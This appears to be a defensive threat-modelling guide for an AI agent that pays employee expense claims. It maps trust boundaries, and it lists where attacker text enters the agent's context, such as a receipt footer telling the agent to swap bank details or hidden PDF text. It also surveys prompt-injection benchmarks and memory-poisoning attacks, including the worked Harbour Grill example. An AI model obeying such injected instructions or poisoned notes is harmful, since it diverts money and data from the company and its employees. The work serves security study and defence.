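Diagrams often fold long-term memory into a single box marked "agent", which leaves out flows 8 and 15, the two steps that memory poisoning depends on. The policy store's passages affect what the agent approves, and somebody has permission to edit them, but a diagram can omit the store because it looks like reference material.

The log is easy to overlook because it seems only to record events. In the first draft, the example agent writes its own log, so an attacker who controls the agent may also control the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs. In one of its scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT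 group.

Teams also treat the model and the program that runs it as one component, which hides flow 10, where the model's text becomes a request that code can reject. They should be kept apart because the program has its own jobs. The criteria that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency sets for government agencies include an orchestration layer, which oversees the whole system, connects agents to their tools and may handle memory retrieval. In the example agent, the program does these jobs, and it is ordinary software that developers can inspect and test.

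### Marking the trust boundaries

Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* notes that diagrams often show trust boundaries as dashed red lines. The letters in the text diagram serve the same purpose:

- **A:** text and images enter from people the company can't vouch for.
- **B:** material from sources of very different reliability enters the same context.
- **C:** the model's output becomes a request to do something.
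- **D:** data or money leaves the company.
- **E:** reviewers begin to rely on a summary that the agent wrote.

Boundary B is the least familiar to engineers used to older software. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary because assumptions about trust build up there without anyone deciding on them. For example, the developers may trust the claims database because the company owns it, even though the receipts in it come from merchants.

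Flow 9 crosses boundary D because the company rents its model and sends every prompt to another firm's computers. Tufts University points out that business or regulatory rules can apply to a boundary, such as a requirement to keep certain data within a particular country's cloud. A company with such a rule for HR records would need to address flow 9 before considering attackers.

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* lists seven checks for each crossing: authentication (who is calling), authorisation (whether they may do this), input validation, output encoding, encryption, rate limiting and logging. These work well for flow 13, where they expose a weakness in authorisation. The bank authenticates the service account and encrypts the connection, but the only authorisation check is the $10,000 limit.

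The checks work less well where documents enter the system. *Templates* rates a boundary as strong if it is authenticated, authorised, validated, encrypted and logged. An employee's upload could meet all five conditions, with the app validating the file's type and size, and the photo could still carry a merchant's instructions into the agent's context. For boundaries A and B, the team should ask who wrote the content as well as who sent it.

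The same form defines a crossing's source as the less trusted side and its destination as the more trusted side. A team that follows this definition literally will leave out flow 14, in which personal data could travel from the company to a stranger. The diagram therefore needs separate lines for data flowing outwards.

### Writing down the assumptions

A diagram always rests on things that nobody has checked. *Templates* recommends writing each assumption as a statement that could turn out to be false, and gives "The system is mostly secure" as an example of one too vague to use. For the example agent, the list might begin like this:

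| Assumption | If it is wrong | How to check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only finance staff can edit the policy store. | An employee could raise their own meal limit. | Export the list of accounts with write access. | Unchecked |
| Reviewers open the receipt before approving a claim. | They may approve claims on the strength of the agent's summary alone. | Watch each reviewer handle ten claims. | Unchecked |
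| The service account can add log entries but can't change old ones. | An attacker who controls the agent could erase the evidence. | Try to change an old entry in a test system. | Unchecked |
| The HR tool returns only a name, grade and department. | Salaries and home addresses enter the context and go to the model's provider. | Read the tool's raw output for one employee. | False: it returns the whole record |

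According to the playbook, the second column is the most important because it shows what the team must analyse again if an assumption fails. The last assumption has already failed here, because flow 7 carries far more personal data than the developers intended. A leak through any route out of the context would therefore be more serious.

Deliberate exclusions belong on the list too. For example, the team might decide not to analyse a dishonest database administrator, because that person could alter claims without using the agent and the company's existing audits should cover that risk. This is sensible as long as the decision is recorded where someone can later find and challenge it.

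### Real permissions and intended ones

The failed HR assumption is an example of a common mistake, drawing the system that the developers meant to build. A design document for the example agent would probably say that it pays claims up to $250, and someone copying from it would write $250 on flow 13, but the service account can pay $10,000.

Microsoft advises modelling the system as it actually operates. A companion Microsoft page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, recommends documenting data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design, when there may be no running system to examine. A team can follow both by documenting the intended permissions first, then comparing them with the real ones as soon as an early version runs. To find the real ones, a developer can export the service account's rights from each connected system and save the complete prompt from a few test claims.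 Any difference is worth recording as a finding, even before anyone knows how an attacker would use it.

Permissions also change after launch. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario of a compromised purchasing agent, the organisation reviewed the agent's access only at deployment, and other agents later came to rely on the purchasing agent's output. A date on the diagram at least shows how old the last check is.

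### What official guidance recommends

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) emphasises mapping more than most official bodies do. Its *Securing Agentic AI*, released in June 2026 after a public consultation, advises system owners to map an agent's workflow and identify where attackers could exploit weaknesses. Its worked examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. Client onboarding is probably the closest to expense processing, since a company taking on a client usually has to make decisions based on the client's own documents.

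A workflow map shows the order of the steps, which a data flow diagram does not. The text diagram doesn't show that the example agent has to search for duplicate receipts before it pays. A workflow map would, but it could easily omit the log, which isn't a step in handling a claim. For an expense agent it's worth having both, and the workflow map can be a list of six or seven lines.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give less help with the drawing. Their short passage on threat modelling recommends up-to-date catalogues of risks, such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems. Later in the guidance, they recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines the system as a whole. The analyst starts with the losses the organisation can't accept, then asks how each command could contribute to them if it came at the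 wrong time, came twice or never came. For instance, a payment is unsafe if it comes before the duplicate search, and a rejection email is harmful if it never arrives. The analyst can find accidents this way as well as attacks. The full method takes time to learn, but a small team can ask these questions about flows 11 to 16 without adopting the rest.

Workflow maps and data flow diagrams do not record what the company needs from each step. In *Towards Securing AI Integrated Business Processes* (2026), Engelberg, Shaked and colleagues argue that existing security frameworks concentrate on the application and neglect the business process around it. They use recruitment as an example. The step that receives applications must keep the company's intellectual property confidential, and the step that selects the best ones must produce a correct result. They then ask whether one AI agent is suitable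 for both steps. Because an applicant could hide instructions in a CV, they suggest that a person share the work of selection. The work is preliminary, and they have not yet built software to answer such questions automatically.

A team can still ask the question by hand. The example agent reads receipts, which contain text from strangers, and also releases payments, which must be decided without any stranger's influence. It does both tasks alone for 2,400 claims a month.

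## Finding where an attacker's text reaches the agent

The example agent decides what to do from whatever is in its context, so the team next needs to find out who can put text there. The data flow diagram shows the main routes, but a label such as "claim, attachments" can cover a dozen items. For a fuller list, a developer can run a few test claims, save the whole prompt for each just before the agent requests payment, and read through them. The team then asks three questions about every item.

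*Who could have written the text?* The sender is often not the author. An employee submits a receipt that a restaurant wrote, for example, and somebody may have edited the photo before the agent received it. Security engineers use the term "untrusted text" for anything that a person outside the company's control could have written or altered. The employee's own note is also untrusted, because a dishonest employee is one of the four attackers.

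A human check protects the company less than it seems to if the reviewer doesn't see everything the model sees. The fake invoices that Sublime Security found in October relied on text that agents could read but people couldn't see. The company's own workflow can also hide information from reviewers. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary doesn't see the receipt, and no reviewer sees the 2,400 claims a month that the agent pays by itself.

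*What can the agent do while the text is in the context?* An injected instruction does damage through the tools that the model can request while the instruction is in the context. A program could limit these to the search tools while the model reads a receipt. In the first draft of the example agent, the program offers every tool in every round, so the answer is the same for every item. Anyone whose text is in the context can try to make the agent send a payment of up to $10,000, change an account number or email any address.

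### The example agent's entry points

The available tools never change, so the last column of the table shows how long each item stays visible to the agent. The first draft has no merchant lookup, but the developers want to add one so that the agent can tell a restaurant from a perfume shop.

| What enters the context | Who could have written it | What a person sees | How long it stays in view |
|---|---|---|---|
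| Receipt image | The merchant, the employee or anyone who edited the photo | The same picture, if someone opens it, though faint print is easy to miss | From upload to payment |
| PDF text layer | Whoever made or edited the PDF | Only the page as drawn, without any white, tiny or off-page text | From upload to payment |
| File metadata, such as title and comments | Whoever made or edited the file | Nothing, unless they open the file's properties | From upload to payment |
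| File name | The sender, or whoever named the file first | Often a shortened version | From upload to payment |
| Claim description | The employee, or someone with their login | The same text, if the claim goes to a reviewer | From upload to payment |
| Forwarded or emailed invoice | The supplier, the employee or any outsider | The visible part of the message | While the agent looks for a matching claim, then until payment |
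| Merchant lookup (planned) | The merchant, its customers or the directory's editors | Nothing, unless they look up the merchant themselves | From the lookup to payment |
| Policy passage | Finance staff and anyone else who can edit the store | The policy document, which may differ from the stored passage | From the search to payment, in every claim that fetches it |
| Other tool results, such as earlier claims and HR records | Employees whose claims match the search, and anyone who can edit an HR record | Usually nothing | From the search to payment |
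| Tool descriptions | The developers, or an outside firm that supplies a tool | Nothing, outside the development team | Every round of every claim |
| Notes from long-term memory | The agent, working from any of the text above | Usually nothing | Any later claim that reads the note |

The claims inbox is the most exposed entry point, because an outsider can email it without logging in or waiting for an employee to buy something. Checking the sender's address would block some of this mail, but not an invoice that an employee forwards, because the message comes from a real employee even though the attachment contains whatever the supplier wrote.

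Tool results are easy to overlook because the agent requested them. When the agent checks a claim for duplicates, the claims database may return a description that another employee wrote months ago, and that employee's text then enters the agent's context. The planned merchant lookup would add the merchant's own description of itself and perhaps customer reviews.

Tool descriptions are a smaller concern here because the company's own developers wrote all of them. A tool from an outside firm would be a greater concern, because the firm could rewrite the description later and the model would read the new version whenever it processed a claim.

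The team can rule out some fields as routes for an attacker's text. If the program accepts only valid dates in the date field and only numbers in the total field, neither field can contain a sentence, although both values can still be false.

### One receipt from upload to payment

Suppose a café adds a line at the foot of its receipts, telling any software that processes expenses to replace the customer's account number with the café's. An honest employee buys a $40 lunch there and claims for it.

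1. **Photo.** The employee photographs the receipt. If they crop the picture just below the total, the line is lost, but only by luck.
2. **Upload.** The app checks the file's type and size, and the line passes both checks. An app that shrank the photo might make small print unreadable, and saving a new copy usually removes metadata. The example app keeps the original file, so everything survives.
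3. **Text extraction.** The program runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the picture into plain text. OCR may miss faint print. But if it picks up the line, the pale grey footnote becomes ordinary text, as prominent as the total.
4. **Assembling the context.** The program adds both the extracted text and the photo. The line therefore has two routes to the model, which may read it in the picture even if OCR missed it. If the program passed on only the date, total, currency and merchant's name, the footer would go no further. However, the name is free text, so a café could register a "name" that contains an instruction.
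5. **The model's first decision.** The model may ignore the line and request the meal rule, as it would for any lunch. If it follows the line, it requests a change to the employee's bank details. The program carries out that request because the service account has the right to edit them.
6. **Later rounds.** A model that ignored the line at first reads it again before it requests the duplicate search and again before it requests the payment.
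7. **Payment.** If the account number has changed, the café receives the $40 and the employee's later reimbursements, until someone notices. The closing message may still say only that the company has paid the claim.

A PDF receipt can take a different route through step 3. Many PDFs contain a text layer, which lets people search the document and copy from it. A program that reads this layer directly will pick up white text on a white background. A program that first draws each page as a picture and then runs OCR will normally miss the white text, because it is invisible in the picture, but will still pick up an instruction printed in black.

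The developers can find out where an attacker's text would reach the agent by putting a harmless marker phrase in each place, such as the footer, the metadata and the file name, and searching the saved prompt for it. This takes about an hour and replaces a lot of guessing about what OCR and file conversion keep.

### False facts and injected instructions

If the agent pays for a lunch that never took place because of a convincing forged receipt, it has done its job correctly on false evidence. A careful accountant might make the same mistake, but would hardly change someone's bank details because of an instruction on a café receipt.

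Invented expenses and prompt injections need different controls. A model that resisted every injection would still pay a claim for a lunch that never happened. Checking that the purchase took place would catch that claim, but it would not catch an injection from a café where the employee had bought lunch.

An attacker can try to direct the agent with a false statement that isn't phrased as an instruction. For example, an employee might write in the claim description that the finance director has already approved an expense. Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, describe a similar case from legal work. An outside party submits a memo to a company's AI assistant, which summarises documents for a deal. The memo falsely states that the company has given up its right to keep certain legal advice confidential. Seven of the eight models they tested then included the confidential analysis in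 the summary. For the expense agent, the program should look up any claimed approval in a record that the employee can't edit.

AI has made fake receipts much easier to produce. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports data from AppZen, which sells expense software. AI-generated receipts rose from 0% of the fraudulent documents that AppZen's platform flagged in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. The article's title is misleading, because the figure leaves out fakes that the software missed and frauds that use a genuine receipt, such as a claim for a family dinner. Part of the rise may come from AppZen getting better at recognising AI-generated images.

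The 70.8% figure comes from 1,471 receipts submitted by 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143 in total. The detected sums were small, at about two receipts per employee and $850 per company. The AI-generated fakes averaged roughly $100, compared with $182 for older ones made from templates, and PYMNTS suggests that people choose low amounts to stay below automatic approval limits. The example agent would pay either amount without review, since its limit is $250.

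PYMNTS also reports a survey for Emburse, another seller of expense software, in which four in ten US employees said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt. That total includes 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one and 6% who recreated a receipt they had lost.

According to PYMNTS, an AI-generated receipt leaves nothing to detect in the image, so matching receipts to card records is the only defence. The claim about images seems too strong, given that AppZen's software somehow flagged 1,471 of these receipts. But a card record is better evidence than an image, because the employee can't generate it. At the example company, many employees pay for lunch with their own cards, and the agent's service account can't access any card records. The company could issue cards for business spending or ask for a bank statement with claims above a certain amount.

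### How often injected instructions work

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal. Published rates for recent models range from zero to well over half. A rate means little unless the reader knows which test was used and how many tries were made.

The security company Gray Swan ran the public competition behind the CAISI finding that at least one injection worked against every model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the model take a specific harmful action. Ordinary code usually checked whether the model did so. In 34 scenarios, a judge model also graded the final message to the user, and the attack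 counted only if that message gave no sign of what had happened.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains an instruction for the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. An expense agent could similarly mislead a reviewer by leaving a warning out of its summary.

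The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant pace throughout the competition, which suggests that they would have found more successful attacks with more effort. One template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. It described the model's environment as simulated and presented the attacker's text as part of the system's controls.

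Dziemian (2026) argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that even a 0.5% attack success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. However, that rate applies to attempts by people trying to break the model, not to ordinary receipts, so the example agent's 3,000 claims a month would not lead to 15 successful attacks. But an attacker can try more than once, which makes a determined attacker's overall chance of success higher than 0.5%.

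Newer models do better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results on a follow-up benchmark called IPI (indirect prompt injection), which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios, some involving unintended financial transactions, and 1,130 attacks selected because they worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

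Anthropic also ran tests in which attackers refined their attacks against the test scenarios. Professional attackers wrote the browser-use attacks. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, both using extended thinking, and includes Cohen and Segal's result for the older model.

| Test | What the figure counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark | Success on one attempt | 0.5% | 0.2% |
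| IPI benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Coding | All attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Browser use | All attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| Browser use | Scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Browser use with safeguards | All attempts | 0.08% | 0% |
| ENT-IPI | Scenarios failed in at least one of three runs | 24% | Not tested |

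Results for more recent models are mixed. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the IPI benchmark. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol scores of 97.13% for indirect injection and 99.99% for direct injection. If the 97.13% counts single attempts, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. Even then, that rate can't be compared with Opus 5's 0.2% unless both companies used the same attacks.

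Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Injection results for one are probably a fair guide to the other in expense work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI saw GPT-6.2 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks get worse during development and adjusted the model in response. This is a reason not to assume that a newer model resists every attack better, although a jailbreak, in which the user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, is different from indirect injection. A team renting either model should look for injection results for that exact version and its settings.

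ENT-IPI reports much worse results. Cohen and Segal ran 147 workplace scenarios, in areas including finance and HR, three times on each of eight models. Eight judge models scored every run for security from 0 to 10, and a model failed a scenario if any run scored below 7. On average, the models failed 75% of the scenarios, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed 58%. In a later round with newer models, GPT-5.6 failed 38%. Cohen and Segal give Opus 4.8's failure rate as 17% in their text but 24% in their table, and the table's count of 35 failures out of 147 matches 24%.

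Alice, which published ENT-IPI, sells agent security and works with model makers to fix the failures it finds, so high failure rates are good for its business. The results may still be right, but a buyer should look for similar findings from someone with less to gain. Gray Swan also sells testing and monitoring, although government institutes and rival model developers helped design its competition.

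### Why the rates differ so much

The table lists rates for Opus 4.8 between 0.08% and 63% (81 of 129 scenarios). Some of this range comes from whether a rate counts attempts or scenarios. For Opus 5, the coding figure of 0.56% means about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, but those successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how often one hostile invoice would work, and the rate per scenario for assessing the risk from a persistent attacker.

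The success rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. In the Gray Swan competition, participants could try an attack, read the model's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

The setting also matters. Attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test but 29.7% in the browser test. Different attackers and scenarios account for some of that difference, but a good result in one kind of work can still be a poor guide to results in another.

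Tests also define failure differently. In the Gray Swan competition, an attack usually succeeded only if it triggered a specific action and stayed hidden. ENT-IPI includes social engineering and false claims of authority, and its judges score the security of the whole run. A model that never follows hidden commands could still do badly on ENT-IPI by accepting a false statement as true, as most models did with the legal memo.

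Safeguards explain the zeros. Opus 5's 0% in the browser test came from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that scans incoming material for injections and blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, but notes that OpenAI said last December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A company that builds its own expense agent on Opus 5 can't assume that the agent has Cowork's protection.

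### Why a low rate may not apply to the expense agent

A fixed test contains only known attacks, but an attacker targeting the expense agent will use whichever attack works. Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security, since a model may withstand familiar attacks and still fail against a new one.

A supplier may also be able to practise elsewhere, refining an invoice against a model they rent themselves and sending the company only the finished version. Anthropic rightly points out that its own tests are generous to attackers, because real ones don't know the target system and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But Dziemian reports that attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

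A dishonest employee is in a stronger position than a supplier because they know the rules, see the outcome of every claim they submit and can reply to the agent's emails. Dziemian and colleagues gave the attacker and the agent one turn each, so their results do not cover attacks that develop over several messages. VentureBeat reports that the testing firm Promptfoo's success rate in jailbreaking the older GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations of several turns. Jailbreaks are a different attack, but an employee who can keep arguing with the agent has a similar advantage.

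The competition's concealment rule makes its attack success rates too low for this agent in one respect. If an attack changed an employee's bank details and the agent mentioned the change in its closing message, the competition would normally have counted the attack as a failure. In the expenses example, that message would arrive after the payment, when the company had already lost the money.

Expense fraud can also look more like normal work than the actions in these tests. The competition's harmful actions were related to the agent's task but always clearly against the user's wishes. Dziemian and colleagues left it to later research to study the effect of making the harmful actions more like the task. An attacker might inject an instruction on a receipt to approve just one $90 dinner that breaks the meal rule. The agent routinely approves dinners, so neither the tool call nor the amount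 would look unusual, and the model would have to detect that the reason for the approval came from the receipt.

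## Checking what the agent remembers

The program discards the context when a claim is finished, so a misleading receipt normally affects only one decision. The agent's long-term memory and the policy store remain afterwards, and they differ in who can influence them.

The agent writes notes to long-term memory while it handles claims, so anyone who submits a claim can influence them. Employees normally can't change the policy store, but they can still benefit when a search of it returns the wrong rule.

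All 2,000 employees share the agent's long-term memory. For each new claim, the program searches the notes in this memory for the three closest in meaning to the claim and adds them to the context.

### The four stages of a memory

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing and forgetting. A company with only one agent can reduce these to four by dropping sharing, since there are no other agents to share with, and considering forgetting together with storing.

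| Stage | What the example agent does | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The model requests a new note, and the program saves it. | Whose claim or message led to this note? |
| Storage | The program keeps the note's text, date and author, and never deletes it. | Can someone find and remove the note, along with any later notes based on it? |
| Retrieval | The program adds the three closest notes to the context. | Which claims will fetch this note, and does it apply to them? |
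| Effect on the decision | The model reads the notes next to the policy passages. | What would the agent have decided without the note? |

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent can write a note without anyone asking it to. Text in the context may tell the agent to remember something, or the developers' standing instructions may tell it to save whatever seems useful. The program may also save the model's summary of a long conversation, or the agent may turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. Standing instructions are the easiest to overlook. An invoice that falsely describes a practice as routine contains no command, but the agent may still save the practice as useful. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that filtering the current prompt can't remove a note the agent has already saved.

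Storage can go wrong without an attacker. According to *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026), a memory that only grows will collect duplicates, stale advice, contradictions and lessons that the agent has generalised too far.

At the retrieval stage, the search compares only meanings. *MAP-Graph* (2026) explains that a score based only on a record's content can't show where the record came from or whether someone has since withdrawn its source. How often the agent reads its memory also matters. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, HERMES, which loads its memory at the start of every session, and OpenClaw, which reads its memory only when the model requests a search. Hostile entries that had reached memory influenced a later session 64.7% of the time in HERMES and 17.4% of the time in OpenClaw.

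To check whether a note changed the agent's decision, a developer can run the same claim with and without the note and compare the results. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison on responses that a single hostile record seemed to have corrupted. Removing the record restored the correct answer in 95.7% of cases.

### Four weeks of card slips

Suppose the company sets no fixed limit for client dinners but requires an itemised receipt and the guests' names. A sales employee starts claiming for dinners at a restaurant called Harbour Grill, attaching only a card slip that shows the total.

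| Week | The claim | The note that the agent saves | Who caused the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45, with a card slip. The description blames a broken printer. | "Harbour Grill could not print an itemised receipt. Card slip accepted." | The sales employee |
| 2 | $80, with a card slip and no explanation. | "Harbour Grill normally gives card slips. These are acceptable." | The sales employee |
| 3 | $130, with a card slip and no names. The description mentions "the usual client". | "Client dinners at Harbour Grill need no itemised receipt or guests' names." | The sales employee |
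| 4 | $240, with a card slip and no names. The dinner was a family birthday. | The agent pays and saves nothing new. | |

A sensible reviewer might also have accepted the explanation about the broken printer. The problem starts in week 2, when the agent treats one exception as normal practice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists this as a fault of persistent memory, which can preserve a weak inference as if it were a stable fact. By week 4 the search returns three consistent notes, and no reviewer sees the claim because it is under $250. OWASP's example of memory poisoning follows the same pattern.

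No single claim contains an instruction to the agent, so a filter for prompt injection would have nothing to find.

In the first draft, the program records the agent as the author of every note, which is true but doesn't show whose claim led to the note. If the program had also saved the claim number, anyone could have looked up the claimant and seen that all three exceptions came from the person now relying on them. No finance reviewer had approved them.

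The claim number would also help if nobody were cheating. Perhaps the printer really was broken, and a different employee takes a client to Harbour Grill in week 5. The agent would pay that claim without an itemised receipt, and a reviewer could use the claim number to see that the exception rested on one person's explanation. If the note had come from a supplier's invoice, the reviewer could use the claim number to find that invoice.

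Some experimental evidence supports keeping this information. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 30 hostile entries in a memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it up. The score rewarded removing hostile entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the hostile ones from returning, so doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1, but it failed when hostile text sat inside a legitimate entry from a trusted source. That could happen here if a finance reviewer copied an employee's explanation into a note.

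Deleting the first note would not undo the damage, because the notes from weeks 2 and 3 would remain. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of spread in five memory systems. In one of them, A-MEM, the researchers used attack text they had refined for that system. Of the later sessions that retrieved a hostile entry, 63% retrieved at least one that A-MEM had written or altered after the original attack. A clean-up therefore has to trace each note to the later ones that relied on it.

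### Attacks through ordinary use

Most evidence on memory attacks is recent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Several such benchmarks have appeared since.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, the best-known attack on agent memory, in which the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, like any other user. It works on agents that save each query with their reasoning and later show the model the most similar saved examples. In one medical test, the attacker wanted questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asked normal questions about A and added a remark that A's records were now under B. The agent reasoned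 accordingly and saved both the question and the reasoning. The attacker repeated this with a shorter remark each time, until the saved question looked innocent but the saved reasoning still led to B's data.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a medical records agent and a general question-answering agent. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the reasoning the attacker wanted, and 76.8% of later queries about the chosen target went wrong. But the agents' memories started nearly empty, and the attacker sent 10 or 15 queries for every 30 or 50 from other users. In a further test, increasing the other users' queries from 25 to 100 cut the success rate on one medical dataset from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate stayed above 80% on another medical dataset and in the shopping test. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the original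 conditions as largely idealised.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested a simpler attack on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker used ordinary conversation to get the agent to save a preference for a risky tool. When given a harmless task in a fresh session, the agent chose that tool over the safe one in 97.2% to 100% of trials. Saved notes about the order of steps made the agent break a required order in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. An expense agent with that fault might pay a claim before checking for duplicates. Neither problem occurred when the memory was empty or held only harmless notes.

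Correcting the agent in conversation did not stop it from going back to the risky tool on later tasks in every trial, because the hostile note was still in its memory. Summarising conversations before saving them worked better, but the preference for the risky tool still survived in 61% to 64% of trials, and when it did, it was as effective as before.

Xu and colleagues also tried storing developers' rules separately from users' preferences and telling the model that the rules took priority. With one software framework, this reduced the attack's success rate to 2.8% for Claude but only to 63.9% for Gemini. With another, Gemini still chose the risky tool every time. A warning in the standing instructions that policy outranks memory is therefore worth having, but it can't be the only protection.

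### How few notes an attacker needs

The program adds only three notes to the context, so an attacker doesn't have to fill the memory. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) gave a data analysis agent a memory of 100 ordinary records and 10 hostile ones that described unsafe shortcuts as proven successes. The hostile records made up 9% of the memory but 47.9% (23 of 48) of the records the agent retrieved for 12 everyday requests. They measured only retrieval, so the figure does not show how often the agent would have taken the shortcuts.

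In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added three hostile records to an agent's memory of 300 and measured which tools it chose. Each task offered a safe tool and a risky one, such as diagnosing a faulty server or shutting it down. The records resembled a technical fact, an incident report and a company policy. All three made the risky tool seem the reasonable choice, but none contained an instruction about which tool to use. The attack's success rate ranged from 50.5% to 85.9% across ten models and three sets of tasks. In one comparison, a mix of the three types succeeded 78.6% of the time, against 59.4% for three records of the same type. For the expense agent, the equivalent choice would be between paying a claim and sending it to a reviewer.

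Those rates come from writing the records directly into the memory. When the attacker had to insert them through conversation, the success rate fell by an average of 9.9 percentage points. It fell to 43.1% when the memory grew to 2,000 records. If the expense agent saved a note for one claim in ten, it would have 300 notes after a month and 2,000 after about seven months.

Dash and colleagues tested an attack close to the Harbour Grill example and called it false precedent insertion. The attacker gives the agent an invented account of a past task that went well, hoping the agent will save it and copy it. OpenClaw saved the account in 31.7% of cases, and 11.7% of the saved accounts influenced a later session, so about 4% of attempts succeeded overall. HERMES saved it in 73.3% of cases, and 35.5% of the saved accounts influenced a later session, so about 26% of attempts succeeded.

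Gao and colleagues tested whether notes that look harmless separately can cause harm together, using a benchmark of 1,227 cases on ten models. Without defences, single harmful records corrupted 45.4% of responses and sets of plausible records corrupted 51.7%. A consistency check before saving reduced this to 4.8% for single records but only to 22.5% for sets. Records that stayed inactive until a particular situation arose, such as the month-end report, corrupted the most responses, 76.7% without defences and 27.8% with the check. A finance reviewer who approved the agent's notes one at a time might also miss the harm in the notes from weeks 1 and 2. The week 3 note should be easier to catch because it contradicts the written rule.

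The newest results are less alarming for a memory that already holds a lot. Yang and colleagues placed hostile text in a single tool result and followed it through later tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna. One example in their paper is an email falsely saying that the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to another address. With refined attack text, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9% to 46% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. That range fell to between 0% and 5.3% in a harder test, where the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations and the agent's tasks covered several kinds of work. Even so, in the worst system, the attack succeeded in at least one later task in 45% of the test runs.

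A full memory may protect the expense agent less than this suggests. Hostile notes compete only with other notes about similar claims, and few employees are likely to eat at Harbour Grill, so the employee's three notes could remain the closest matches for years.

### Which assumptions fit the expense agent

| What the researchers assumed | Whether it holds for the example agent |
|---|---|
| All users share one memory (Dong and colleagues). | Yes. One employee's claim can lead to a note that affects everybody else's. |
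| The attacker has only ordinary access (Dong and colleagues, Xu and colleagues). | Yes. Employees submit claims, and suppliers' invoices arrive with them. |
| The memory starts almost empty (Dong and colleagues). | Only in the first weeks after launch. |
| The agent saves its full reasoning as an example to copy (Dong and colleagues). | Partly. It saves short notes, but a note about a past decision can have a similar effect. |
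| The agent runs code that it finds in documents (Srivastava and He). | No. It has no tool for running code. |
| The attacker can run a copy of the memory software (Zhang and colleagues). | Only if the company uses a publicly available system with its standard instructions. |
| The agent saves users' preferences about tools (Xu and colleagues). | It could, because nothing limits what it writes. It has no good reason to. |

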